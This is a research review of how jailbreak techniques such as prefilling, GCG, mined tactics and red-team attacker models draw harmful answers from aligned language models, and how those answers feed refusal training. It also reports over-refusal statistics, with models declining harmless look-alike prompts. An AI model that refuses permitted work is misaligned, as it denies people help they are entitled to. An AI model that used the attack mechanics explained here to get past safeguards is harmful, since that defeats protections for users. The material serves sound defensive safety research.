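# Using jailbreak techniques to generate training data for refusals in language models

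## What refusal training needs, and why harmful answers are hard to obtain

Developers train most public large language models to decline harmful requests, often by showing the model a safe and a harmful answer to the same request and making the safe one more likely. Safe answers are easy to get, but a model that reliably declines harmful requests seldom writes harmful ones. Since 2023, researchers have therefore used attack techniques to get harmful answers from these models, then trained on those answers.

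### How a model writes an answer, and how it refuses

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" should get most of the probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. Because each token becomes input for the next, a model that starts an answer about a museum's opening hours with "Unfortunately" will very probably go on to write that the museum is closed.

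The probability of a whole answer, as Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) write it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

Here x is the request, y is the answer, |y| is its length in tokens, and π is the probability that the model assigns. The sum is the answer's log-likelihood. It is never positive, and a value closer to zero means a more likely answer. A token with probability 0.5 adds about −0.69.

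A refusal is an answer in which the model declines a request. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a mild example in which a user asks what tools would cut down a stop sign and GPT-4 declines to help. Researchers in this literature call a model "aligned" if it has been trained to refuse harmful requests, a much narrower use of the word than elsewhere in AI safety.

A jailbreak is a technique that makes an aligned model answer a request it would normally refuse. Wei and colleagues define it as sending a modified prompt in place of the plain one to try to get an answer to the original question. In the stop-sign case, GPT-4 answered after the prompt gained an extra instruction about how the answer should begin. Other jailbreaks leave the request unchanged and alter the answer while the model is writing it. These work because, as the museum example suggests, the model continues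 whatever text is in front of it, including words that somebody else put there.

### Training on refusals and training on pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to teach refusals. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with the answer they want, and adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-likelihood of that answer. For the stop-sign question, the answer might be a polite two-sentence refusal. Such data is easy to produce because any aligned model can write refusals in bulk.

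This procedure doesn't include the harmful answer. Probabilities sum to one, so making refusals more likely lowers the total probability of all other responses, but the training doesn't determine which of them become less likely. If refusals take up 95% of the probability, the other 5% might go to advice on reporting a damaged sign or to a detailed comparison of saws.

Preference training adds the missing text. Each example holds a request, a chosen response and a rejected response, and the objective rewards the model for scoring the chosen response above the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the best-known objective of this type, DPO. Each DPO training step raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger effect when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov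 and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

Unlike a refusal alone, a rejected response gives training a specific text to make less likely and focuses training on harmful answers that are still probable under the model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) introduces a training method with separate losses for moving the model towards refusals and away from harmful text. The "toward" loss, −log π(refusal | x), trains the model to give a fixed refusal, much as SFT would. The "away" loss, −log(1 − π(t | x)), increases with the probability the model assigns to a harmful target text t, so computing it requires having such a text.

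### The SimPO loss

Chae, Jin and Kim (2025), in *From Threat to Tool*, whose RAAI method obtains harmful answers by injecting a set phrase into the model's answer, train on the resulting pairs with an objective called SimPO. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) proposed it in *SimPO* as a simpler alternative to DPO. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

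The first two terms are average log-likelihoods per token, scaled by a constant β that sets how sharply the loss changes with the gap between them. The margin γ is how far the chosen response must be ahead for the pair to count as won. The function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one. The negative logarithm turns that probability into a penalty that is close to zero when the chosen response is well ahead and grows as it falls behind. Meng and colleagues got good results with β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

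Chae and colleagues used β = 2.5 and γ = 0.5 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Suppose that before training the refusal averages −0.8 per token and the harmful answer −0.5, so the model favours the harmful answer. The scaled scores are −2.0 and −1.25. Their difference is −0.75, and subtracting the margin gives −1.25. σ(−1.25) is about 0.22, so the loss is about 1.50. If the averages after some training are −0.4 and −1.4, the scaled scores are −1.0 and −3.5. Their difference is 2.5, and subtracting the margin gives 2.0. σ(2.0) is about 0.88, so the loss is about 0.13. The slope of the loss also shrinks from roughly 0.78 to 0.12, so the pair now pushes the two scores apart less than a sixth as hard as before.

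Dividing by length determines whether the model learns from refusal pairs, because refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long. Suppose the refusal in the first case has 10 tokens and the harmful answer has 250. Without division, their log-likelihoods are −8 and −125, so the refusal seems to be far ahead only because it has fewer tokens. The loss would be practically zero and the model would learn nothing from the pair, even though it still assigns the harmful answer a higher likelihood per token.

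Meng and colleagues saw this failure when they trained a version of SimPO without the division by length. When the chosen response was shorter, the model ended up scoring the rejected one higher per token. The win rate of one Mistral model on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat answers, also fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. However, their training data was about helpfulness, and they acknowledge that SimPO does not explicitly take safety into account. Chae and colleagues apply the length argument to refusals, where it is if anything stronger, but they did not compare SimPO with another objective.

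DPO differs in that it scores each answer by how far its probability has moved from the one given by a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before preference training, with no margin and no division by length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

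*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the reference model acts as an implicit constraint, keeping the trained model near its starting point. SimPO has no such constraint and relies on a low learning rate and varied data instead. But in Meng and colleagues' test, it ran about 20% faster than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less GPU memory.

### The missing half of the pair

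Both objectives need a chosen and a rejected response for every request. An aligned model readily supplies the chosen response, which is a refusal, but the rejected response is a harmful answer that its earlier training taught it not to write.

Chae and colleagues measured how rarely models give harmful answers without being attacked. They put the requests from four safety benchmarks to three models, and four judges, each a classifier or language model, labelled the answers as harmful, safe or refusing. They report an average harmful rate of 2.15% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4.69% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The sixteen figures for the Llama model in their table average closer to 1.1%, which would make the shortage worse. Even at 2.15%, the 2,000 harmful requests they later used for training would produce only about 43 rejected responses. Sampling each request many times would produce more,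 though probably for the borderline requests first.

Mistral-7B-Instruct, by contrast, has a reported rate of 26.76%, so it generates a fair number of its own rejected responses. Successful refusal training causes the shortage of harmful answers, which should get worse as models get safer.

Developers have three usual ways round this. The first is human annotation, in which people write or label the answers. Chae and colleagues describe it as expensive and slow, and add that the labels can go out of date as safety norms change. Annotators also mostly choose between answers that a model has already written. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the models used for the well-known safety datasets. A 52-billion-parameter model wrote the answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF harmlessness data, a 7-billion-parameter model called Alpaca wrote those in BeaverTails, and several relatives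 of Alpaca wrote those in SafeRLHF. People sorted the harmful answers from the safe ones, but the harmful answers had to come from models that still gave them. Researchers continue to use such data. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), for instance, uses the harmful responses in PKU-SafeRLHF for training.

The second remedy is to use an auxiliary model, either a less aligned one that writes the harmful answers or a critic that generates and ranks alternatives. Somebody has to obtain and run that model and check its output. Its answers also differ in style from those of the model being trained, and Wang and colleagues found that mixing sources in this way can undo much of the safety benefit.

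Multi-stage red teaming is the most laborious of the three. Developers deliberately attack a model to find its failures, train it on what they find, and attack again. Mazeika and colleagues argue that doing this by hand scales poorly because people cannot explore the full range of situations a model may encounter. Automating it takes a lot of computation. GCG, an algorithm that searches for text to append to a request, needed 20 minutes on an A100 processor to produce a single test case against a 7-billion-parameter model. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the computation by updating old test cases instead of starting afresh, but their training run still took 16 hours on eight A100s.

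### What the tests measure

Whether any of this makes a model safer depends on whether harmful requests are plain or wrapped in an attack. A model can refuse a plain request, such as the bare question about the stop sign, but answer the same question when an attack is added. The harmful rate is the share of answers to a set of harmful requests that a judge labels harmful. When an attack accompanies the requests, this share is called the attack success rate. Llama 2 7B Chat had the lowest or second-lowest average attack success rate of the models Mazeika and colleagues compared, but GCG still succeeded against it 31.8% of the time.

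Research in this area often uses four collections of harmful requests, all of them plain requests to which an experimenter can add an attack. HarmBench is the broadest, with 510 harmful behaviours, of which 400 are text-only and the rest involve images. Some of the text requests come with background material, so a search engine would help little in answering them. In a small check, a member of the HarmBench team spent up to ten minutes per request on Google and could answer half of a sample of AdvBench requests, but none of the HarmBench requests with background material. To separate a model's safety from its competence, HarmBench counts an answer as harmful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the result is wrong. Its "Direct Request" condition sends the plain request as a baseline for the attacks.

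Despite its name, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides 100 plain harmful requests and keeps the attack prompts in a separate archive. It also includes 100 harmless requests on matching topics, which show whether a model is merely reacting to alarming keywords. It avoids two faults of older datasets, which contain duplicates and requests that no text could fulfil.

Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, one of those older sets, by having an uncensored model write requests based on their own examples. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) gives its size as 520 instructions. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) created HEx-PHI in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by taking 11 categories of prohibited use from OpenAI's and Meta's policies and writing 30 requests for each. One category is tailored financial advice,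 so a "harmful" answer on HEx-PHI can be a policy breach that few people would find alarming.

Chao and colleagues took 18% of their harmful requests from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so good results on all four sets are not four independent confirmations.

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests in all four sets, and only the harmless requests in JailbreakBench would reveal the problem. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It contains 250 safe questions worded like unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe counterparts. It distinguishes full refusals from partial ones, in which the model declines and then answers anyway, or answers only in part. With its original standing instructions, Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model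 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without those instructions, it fully refused 14% and partially refused 15.6%.

Researchers mostly measure general ability with MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Both are reasonable checks on whether safety training has damaged a model's knowledge, but they are not very sensitive to preference training. Meng and colleagues compared many preference objectives on helpfulness data and found that MMLU scores barely fell and ARC scores generally rose. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, nearly every method lowered the score in at least one setting. A model whose MMLU and ARC scores hold steady may still have become worse at multi-step reasoning.

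## Attack prompts become training data, 2023 to 2024

Early work that trained models on attacks used the attack prompts but not the harmful answers they produced. Researchers took prompts that had got past a model's refusals, wrote a refusal for each, and fine-tuned the model to give those refusals. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with harder requests, and it needs no harmful answers, so the shortage of them is not a problem.

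### Imitating handwritten attacks

Writing good attack prompts by hand is slow, and the prompts that language models generated in bulk before 2023 tended to be short, blunt and easy to refuse. In *Attack Prompt Generation for Red Teaming and Defending Large Language Models*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches. They collected handwritten jailbreak prompts from earlier research and public websites and added a note to each explaining why it worked. They then gave GPT-3.5 three annotated prompts at a time and asked it to write a similar one. They sent each new prompt to a target model and had GPT-3.5 score the answer for harm from 0 to 10. If the answer scored above 5, they added the prompt to the pool from which they drew later examples.

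The resulting datasets, called SAP for "semi-automatic attack prompts", cover eight topics, including fraud and terrorism. The number in each name is the number of prompts per topic, so SAP5 has 40 prompts and SAP200 has 1,600. GPT-3.5's own answers to SAP30 had an average harm score of 8.70, compared with 5.41 for the handwritten Dual-Use set and 0.63 for the automatically generated BAD+ set.

The defence used the same method in a loop. Deng and colleagues tested the target model on a starting set of prompts, kept those that still worked, and had GPT-3.5 write more like them. They then fine-tuned the target to answer them with a stock refusal and tested it again. The loop changes the examples GPT-3.5 imitates but doesn't train GPT-3.5 itself. Some later methods train the attacker too.

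Deng and colleagues tried this on two sizes of Alpaca, a model with no specific safety training. For the 7-billion-parameter version, a starting set of 40 prompts reduced the average score from 8.49 to 0.01 on SAP20, from 6.63 to 2.14 on Dual-Use, and from 4.12 to 1.69 on BAD+. The Dual-Use and BAD+ results are more informative because the SAP20 prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts. However, Alpaca had so little safety training to begin with that training it to refuse plain harmful requests might have achieved much of the gain, and they did not test this.

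More prompts did not always help. On the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca, SAP10 lowered the Dual-Use score from 6.33 to 1.06, but SAP30 lowered it only to 4.57. Deng and colleagues describe overfitting in which the model adds stray text after its refusals, and the grader scores these responses as more harmful. Some of the apparent loss of safety may therefore be a grading problem. Writing new prompts in each round, instead of reusing a fixed set, reduced the overfitting.

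They also ran five reading and reasoning benchmarks. Scores on ARC-Easy, BoolQ and RACE moved by less than one percentage point. After training with SAP5, the smaller model fell from 87.0% to 80.7% on COPA, a test of causal reasoning. The lower figure may be 87.0% with two digits swapped, since every other COPA score in the table is a whole percentage. None of the benchmarks tests whether the model had started refusing harmless requests.

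### An attacker trained for variety

GPT-3.5 could only imitate the attacks it saw. Other researchers trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a prompt drew a harmful answer, but such attackers tend to repeat one prompt that works. In an extreme case from *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an attacker trained with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, succeeded 98% of the time against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. It wrote almost the same prompt every time, and its prompts failed completely against nine of ten other models.

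Lee and colleagues used GFlowNet fine-tuning instead. It trains the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so a prompt with half the reward of another still comes up half as often. The reward for a prompt x is

$$R(x)=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p(\text{harmful}\mid x,y)\big]\right)\cdot p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

The first factor depends on how confident a judge is that the target model's answers y are harmful, averaged over five sampled answers. The second is the prompt's probability under a frozen copy of the attacker from before this training, which discourages gibberish. The constants β and γ set how sharply each factor separates good prompts from mediocre ones. Training minimises

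$$\mathcal{L}=\left(\log\frac{Z\,p_\theta(x)}{R(x)}\right)^{2}$$

where p_θ(x) is the attacker's probability of writing x, and Z is a number that training adjusts along with the attacker. The loss is zero when p_θ(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the proportionality that the method is after.

Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1, which raises the judge's score to the tenth power. A prompt whose answers always score 0.9 gets a first factor of 0.35, and one whose answers always score 0.8 gets 0.11. If the two prompts sound equally natural, the attacker writes the first about three times as often as the second.

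In practice the second factor can outweigh the first. Two of their example prompts were almost equally effective, but one had a log-likelihood of −26 and the other, a longer sentence, −83. With γ = 1, that difference favours the shorter prompt by a factor of more than a trillion trillion. They therefore added a second stage, in which they trained the original attacker to imitate, with equal weight, every first-stage prompt that passed a threshold on both factors. The success rate against Gemma-2b-it rose from 11.6% after the first stage to 85.2% after the second.

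To test the prompts as training data, Lee and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each of six attackers, had Gemma-2b-it write a refusal to each prompt, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma on each attacker's set. They then tested every copy on prompts from all six attackers. The copy trained on the two-stage GFlowNet prompts gave harmful answers to 3.8% of that attacker's prompts, while the other five copies gave harmful answers to between 81% and 92% of them.

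Lee and colleagues present the result as robustness to other reinforcement-learning attackers, but the two they compared, REINFORCE and a method with a bonus for novelty, scored zero against all six copies. Those tests therefore don't show that any copy is more robust than another. Better evidence comes from an attacker that saw five example prompts and wrote more. It succeeded 1.7% of the time against the GFlowNet-trained copy and 15% to 18.5% of the time against four of the others. (For the remaining copy, trained on the novelty method's prompts, two figures in the published table appear to be swapped.) One of those four copies had trained on this attacker's prompts and still failed 15.2% of the time, perhaps because Gemma already refused most of them and so had little to learn.

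Scores on six general benchmarks changed by about one point at most. GSM8K went from 0.8% to 1.4%, which is too low to reveal any damage to mathematical reasoning. None of the tests measured over-refusal. Most of the example prompts are fairly direct harmful requests that the model failed to refuse, and Lee and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work.

### Tactics from real conversations

Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, collected jailbreak tactics from real chatbot conversations. They searched two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for prompts that a moderation tool had flagged and that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to separate the plain request from the tactics in almost 17,000 prompts, which yielded about 105,000 instances of tactics in 5,700 clusters.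 These included familiar tactics, such as fictional settings, and some that had received little attention, such as putting a content warning before the harmful part or hiding it in a joke. A sample of 500 prompts from the HH-RLHF dataset yielded only 66 distinct tactics.

Jiang and colleagues built a training set, WildJailbreak, from these tactics. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests, and GPT-4 and Mixtral rewrote them with two to seven randomly chosen tactics each. Filters removed rewrites that had lost the harmful intent, leaving 82,728 disguised requests. GPT-3.5 wrote a detailed refusal to each plain request, and the team reused that refusal for the disguised versions.

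The other half of the set is harmless. It includes 50,050 plain questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to exterminate pests in a house, and 78,706 harmless requests written with the same tactics so that they look like jailbreaks. One of these requests uses coded language and imaginary rules to ask why left-handed people face bias at work. GPT-3.5 wrote helpful answers to both kinds. The full set contains about 262,000 prompt-response pairs.

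Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 from WildJailbreak, drawn equally from its four types. The attack success rate on plain HarmBench requests was 3.1%, compared with 59.1% without the WildJailbreak data. On "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, a family of handwritten jailbreak templates from another source, the rate was 14.0%, compared with 66.0%. MMLU scores barely changed, but GSM8K scores fell from 35.0% to 33.0%, and scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 45.0% to 42.4%.

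### What the harmless look-alikes contributed

Jiang and colleagues then left out parts of WildJailbreak and trained again. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better throughout.

| WildJailbreak data in training | Refusal of harmless jailbreak-like prompts | Refusal of safe XSTest questions | Attack success, WildJailbreak test | Attack success, DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 8.4 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
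| All four types | 1.6 | 8.8 | 1.7 | 14.0 |
| Plain and disguised harmful | 54.4 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 36.7 |
| Disguised harmful and harmless | 2.8 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 |
| Disguised harmful | 54.8 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 44.3 |
| Plain harmful | 2.0 | 10.4 | 58.2 | 49.3 |

Without any look-alikes in its training data, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. The fourth and fifth rows show the effect of adding disguised look-alikes, which cut the refusal rate on these prompts from 54.8% to 2.8%. XSTest would have barely detected the problem, because the model had learned to refuse prompts written like jailbreaks and XSTest's questions are plainly worded.

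The DAN result is more surprising, because look-alikes train the model to comply with prompts that resemble jailbreaks. Yet adding them lowered the success rate of DAN prompts, a different family of jailbreaks, from 36.7% to 14.0%. One possible explanation is that a model trained only on attacks can do well in training by refusing anything written in their style, which helps little against attacks in another style. When harmless prompts share that style, the model can only reliably tell the two apart by the request itself.

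Later work supports the view that training models to refuse harmful prompts also makes them refuse harmless look-alikes, but suggests that adding look-alikes to the training data only partly solves the problem. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), refusals of both kinds of prompt rise together during safety training because both push the model's parameters in similar directions. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained two Llama 3 models on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, which raised refusal of harmless look-alikes from 14–22% to 74–94%. Mixing in an equal number of look-alikes reduced this only to 30–72%, and raised attack success by 2 to 6 points.

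Scale may explain the difference from Jiang and colleagues' 1.6%. They trained a base model on about 100,000 look-alikes and 300,000 general examples, whereas Gupta and colleagues used roughly 1,200 look-alikes on models that already refused too much. The choice of look-alikes also seems to matter. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), harmless prompts built from the innocent wording in harmful training requests reduced over-refusal more than generic harmless data did.

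WildJailbreak is still in use. It supplies a third of the default fine-tuning mix in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), and developers use its held-out prompts as a test. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports results for several models, including K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that handled 99.6% of the harmful prompts safely but only 5.7% of the harmless ones appropriately.

### Varied prompts, uniform answers

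This work varied the prompts but left the refusals much the same. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, found that 4.8% of the two-word sequences in WildJailbreak's safety answers were distinct, against 20.5% in general training data. They link such repetition to over-refusal, reporting that false refusals on XSTest rose from 63% to 84% as safety data grew from none to 40% of the mix. Those figures are questionable, since a model with no safety data should not refuse most harmless questions, and Jiang and colleagues' model, with 40% of its data from WildJailbreak, refused 8.8%. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, offer more direct evidence. They split refusals into the stock apology and the reason for declining, and found that training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals at a similar level of safety.

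More varied refusals would still leave harmful answers out of the training data, although several of these methods had already generated them. In Deng and colleagues' loop, the target model generated a harmful answer to every prompt that entered the pool. Lee and colleagues sampled five answers to each candidate prompt. Gupta and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 disguised requests and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave both safe and harmful answers to 2,388 of them. Each of those 2,388 requests therefore had a possible chosen response and a possible rejected one from the same model. All three groups used the harmful answers to score prompts and trained only on refusals or other safe answers.

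Like any SFT on refusals, this training has no loss term that penalizes harmful text. *ORPO* (2024) adds a penalty on rejected responses to ordinary fine-tuning. When it was applied to general preference data, the log-likelihood of the rejected responses fell during training.

Jiang and colleagues found a related problem when they fine-tuned on existing public safety data, including the chosen responses from HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF. Attack success on HarmBench was 66.0%, higher than with no safety data at all. They argue that a chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, so it may be a poor text to imitate. If so, much of the useful information in those datasets was in the comparison between responses, which SFT discards.

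Harmful answers saved from jailbreaks would have been imperfect training data, because an answer to a disguised request often keeps the disguise. Chae and colleagues found that GPTFuzzer, which generates variations on handwritten jailbreak templates, often produced theatrical answers. A model trained to avoid such answers might learn to avoid only the theatrics and still give the same information plainly. In June 2025, they still described using attacks to write the rejected response as largely unexplored.

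## Teaching a model to refuse after a harmful opening, 2024

In June 2024, another group did use harmful answers in refusal training, but only as text for the model to break off from. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a problem they call shallow safety alignment. If they are right, safety training does little to prevent a harmful answer once the model has started without its usual refusal, and training on more refusals that start at the first word won't fix this.

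### How deep safety training goes

Refusals usually begin with stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To measure the effect of such phrases by themselves, Qi and colleagues took the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, and started its answers with refusal phrases. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a refusal phrase and to between 2.1% and 16.4% with one, depending on the phrase. "I apologize, but I cannot" worked best, while "I apologize" alone gave a rate of 14.4%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, refusal phrases lowered the rate from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

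Text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, and a base model has already learned this from ordinary writing. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making refusal phrases likely at the start of a response and changing nothing else.

To check whether training takes the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base versions. They paired the 330 HEx-PHI requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position k in a harmful answer h, they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

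$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(v\mid x,h_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(v\mid x,h_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v\mid x,h_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the result is zero when the models assign identical probabilities. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. A few words into a harmful answer, the aligned model predicts much the same continuation as a model with no safety training.

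Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, found a similar concentration in the vocabulary. They identified the 50 tokens that safety training had boosted most in answers to harmful requests, including "cannot". Raising the scores of these tokens throughout the answer cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same with 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. But banning the 50 boosted tokens increased the rate only to 41.5%, so the model evidently has other ways to refuse.

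Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example answers don't start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning has the same gap because it scores the model's own answers. Once nearly all of those open with a refusal, there are few harmful openings to penalise. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), from the following month, also criticises safety data for placing refusals only at the start.

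*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason why training favours the early tokens of a refusal. When training raises the likelihood of a target token with probability p, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, so the model learns little from tokens it already expects. After "I cannot", a base model already expects more refusal, so most of the learning happens on the words that start the refusal. Lyu and colleagues prove this for SFT and DPO on the assumption that later tokens have probabilities close to one. In their measurements, however, the average probability settled at around 0.5, where the gradient is still half its maximum. The argument explains why training favours early tokens, but not why it would leave later ones untouched. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*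 (2025) had offered a similar account based on gradients.

### Why prefilling works

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of everything after it:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\cdot\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Qi and colleagues point out that training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. In the extreme case, the first factor is zero and the second is one, so the model would never begin the harmful answer but would always complete it if someone else supplied the first token.

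Even in a less extreme case, safety training can make a harmful answer much less likely by changing the probability of only its first token. Suppose the answer has 250 tokens with an average log-likelihood of −0.5, for a total of −125. If training lowers the first token's log-likelihood from −0.5 to −12, the total falls to −136.5. The answer becomes about 100,000 times less likely, but its average log-likelihood per token falls only from −0.50 to −0.55.

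Prefilling means fixing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. It removes the first factor, since the attacker has already written that part, and leaves the one that safety training barely touched. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answers harmful requests unprompted, but it gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time after five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% of the time after 40. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, and in 2024 Anthropic offered prefilling to users of Claude as a way to steer its answers. (Prefilling is also a natural comparison for RAAI, which inserts its phrase while the model is writing.)

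Other attacks exploit the same weakness less directly. GCG usually chooses the text it appends to the prompt by maximising the likelihood of an agreeable opening, on the assumption that the rest of the answer will follow. Random sampling can also work, with an attacker generating answers under dozens of sampling settings and keeping the most harmful one. This requires only one answer that omits the model's usual refusal phrase.

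### Safety recovery examples

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train the model on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. They call these safety recovery examples.

1. They collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from existing red-teaming data, and checked that none appeared in their test sets.
2. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model they wanted to improve, wrote a refusal to each request.
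3. A jailbroken copy of the same model wrote a harmful answer to each. The jailbreak was further training on harmful examples, which had removed the copy's refusals. Each request x now had a harmful answer h and a refusal r.
4. Each time a triplet came up in training, they drew a cut-off point k. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it was a random whole number from 1 to 100.
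5. They placed the first k tokens of the harmful answer after the request and trained the model to continue with the refusal.

For the stop-sign question, the response in such an example might start to recommend a tool, break off mid-sentence and decline to help. The text is incoherent, so human writers and the model itself would be unlikely to produce it.

Training on refusals alone might make the model less useful, so they mixed in ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with answers that Llama-2-7B-Chat had written before the new training. These examples teach the model to keep answering harmless requests as it did before. The full objective is

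$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

where x′ and y′ are an ordinary instruction and its answer, and α is the weight on safety. They set α to 0.2 by putting 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones in each batch. Ten passes over the 256 triplets come to only 160 updates. They would have preferred to use the method during the original safety training, but Meta has not published its data or procedure for Llama 2.

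### What the training achieved

The table gives attack success rates in percent. GPT-4 scored each answer on a five-point scale, and only answers with the highest score counted as harmful.

| Attack | Requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | HEx-PHI | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | HEx-PHI | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0 | 4.5 |
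| GCG | HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG | AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Sampling under many settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Sampling under many settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The prefilling results are the strongest, as expected, because the model was trained on that situation. All the test openings were also shorter than the longest training openings. But the test openings came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and the training openings from Llama, so the model had learned to do more than recognise harmful text from one source. The improvement against GCG matters more in one respect, because the training data contained no GCG attacks, although GCG still succeeded almost a fifth of the time.

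The model became slightly less useful, with its win rate on AlpacaEval against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Qi and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) later used XSTest to measure it in models trained this way. They report that over-refusal rose on Llama 2, but a Gemma-2-9B model refused 12.8% of the safe questions after training, down from 14.0% before.

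Qi and colleagues also left out an important control, a model trained on the same requests with plain refusals and no harmful openings. Lyu and colleagues ran this control with the same 256 triplets and the same Llama model. Prefilling with 25 to 100 harmful tokens still succeeded 75% to 84% of the time after training on plain refusals, compared with 4% to 21% after training on refusals that followed a harmful opening. The harmful openings therefore account for nearly all of the protection against prefilling. Lyu and colleagues always cut the harmful answer at 50 tokens in training, and attack success rose from 9.0% with 50-token prefills to 20.9% with 100-token prefills.

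### Stopping a harmful answer and imitating one

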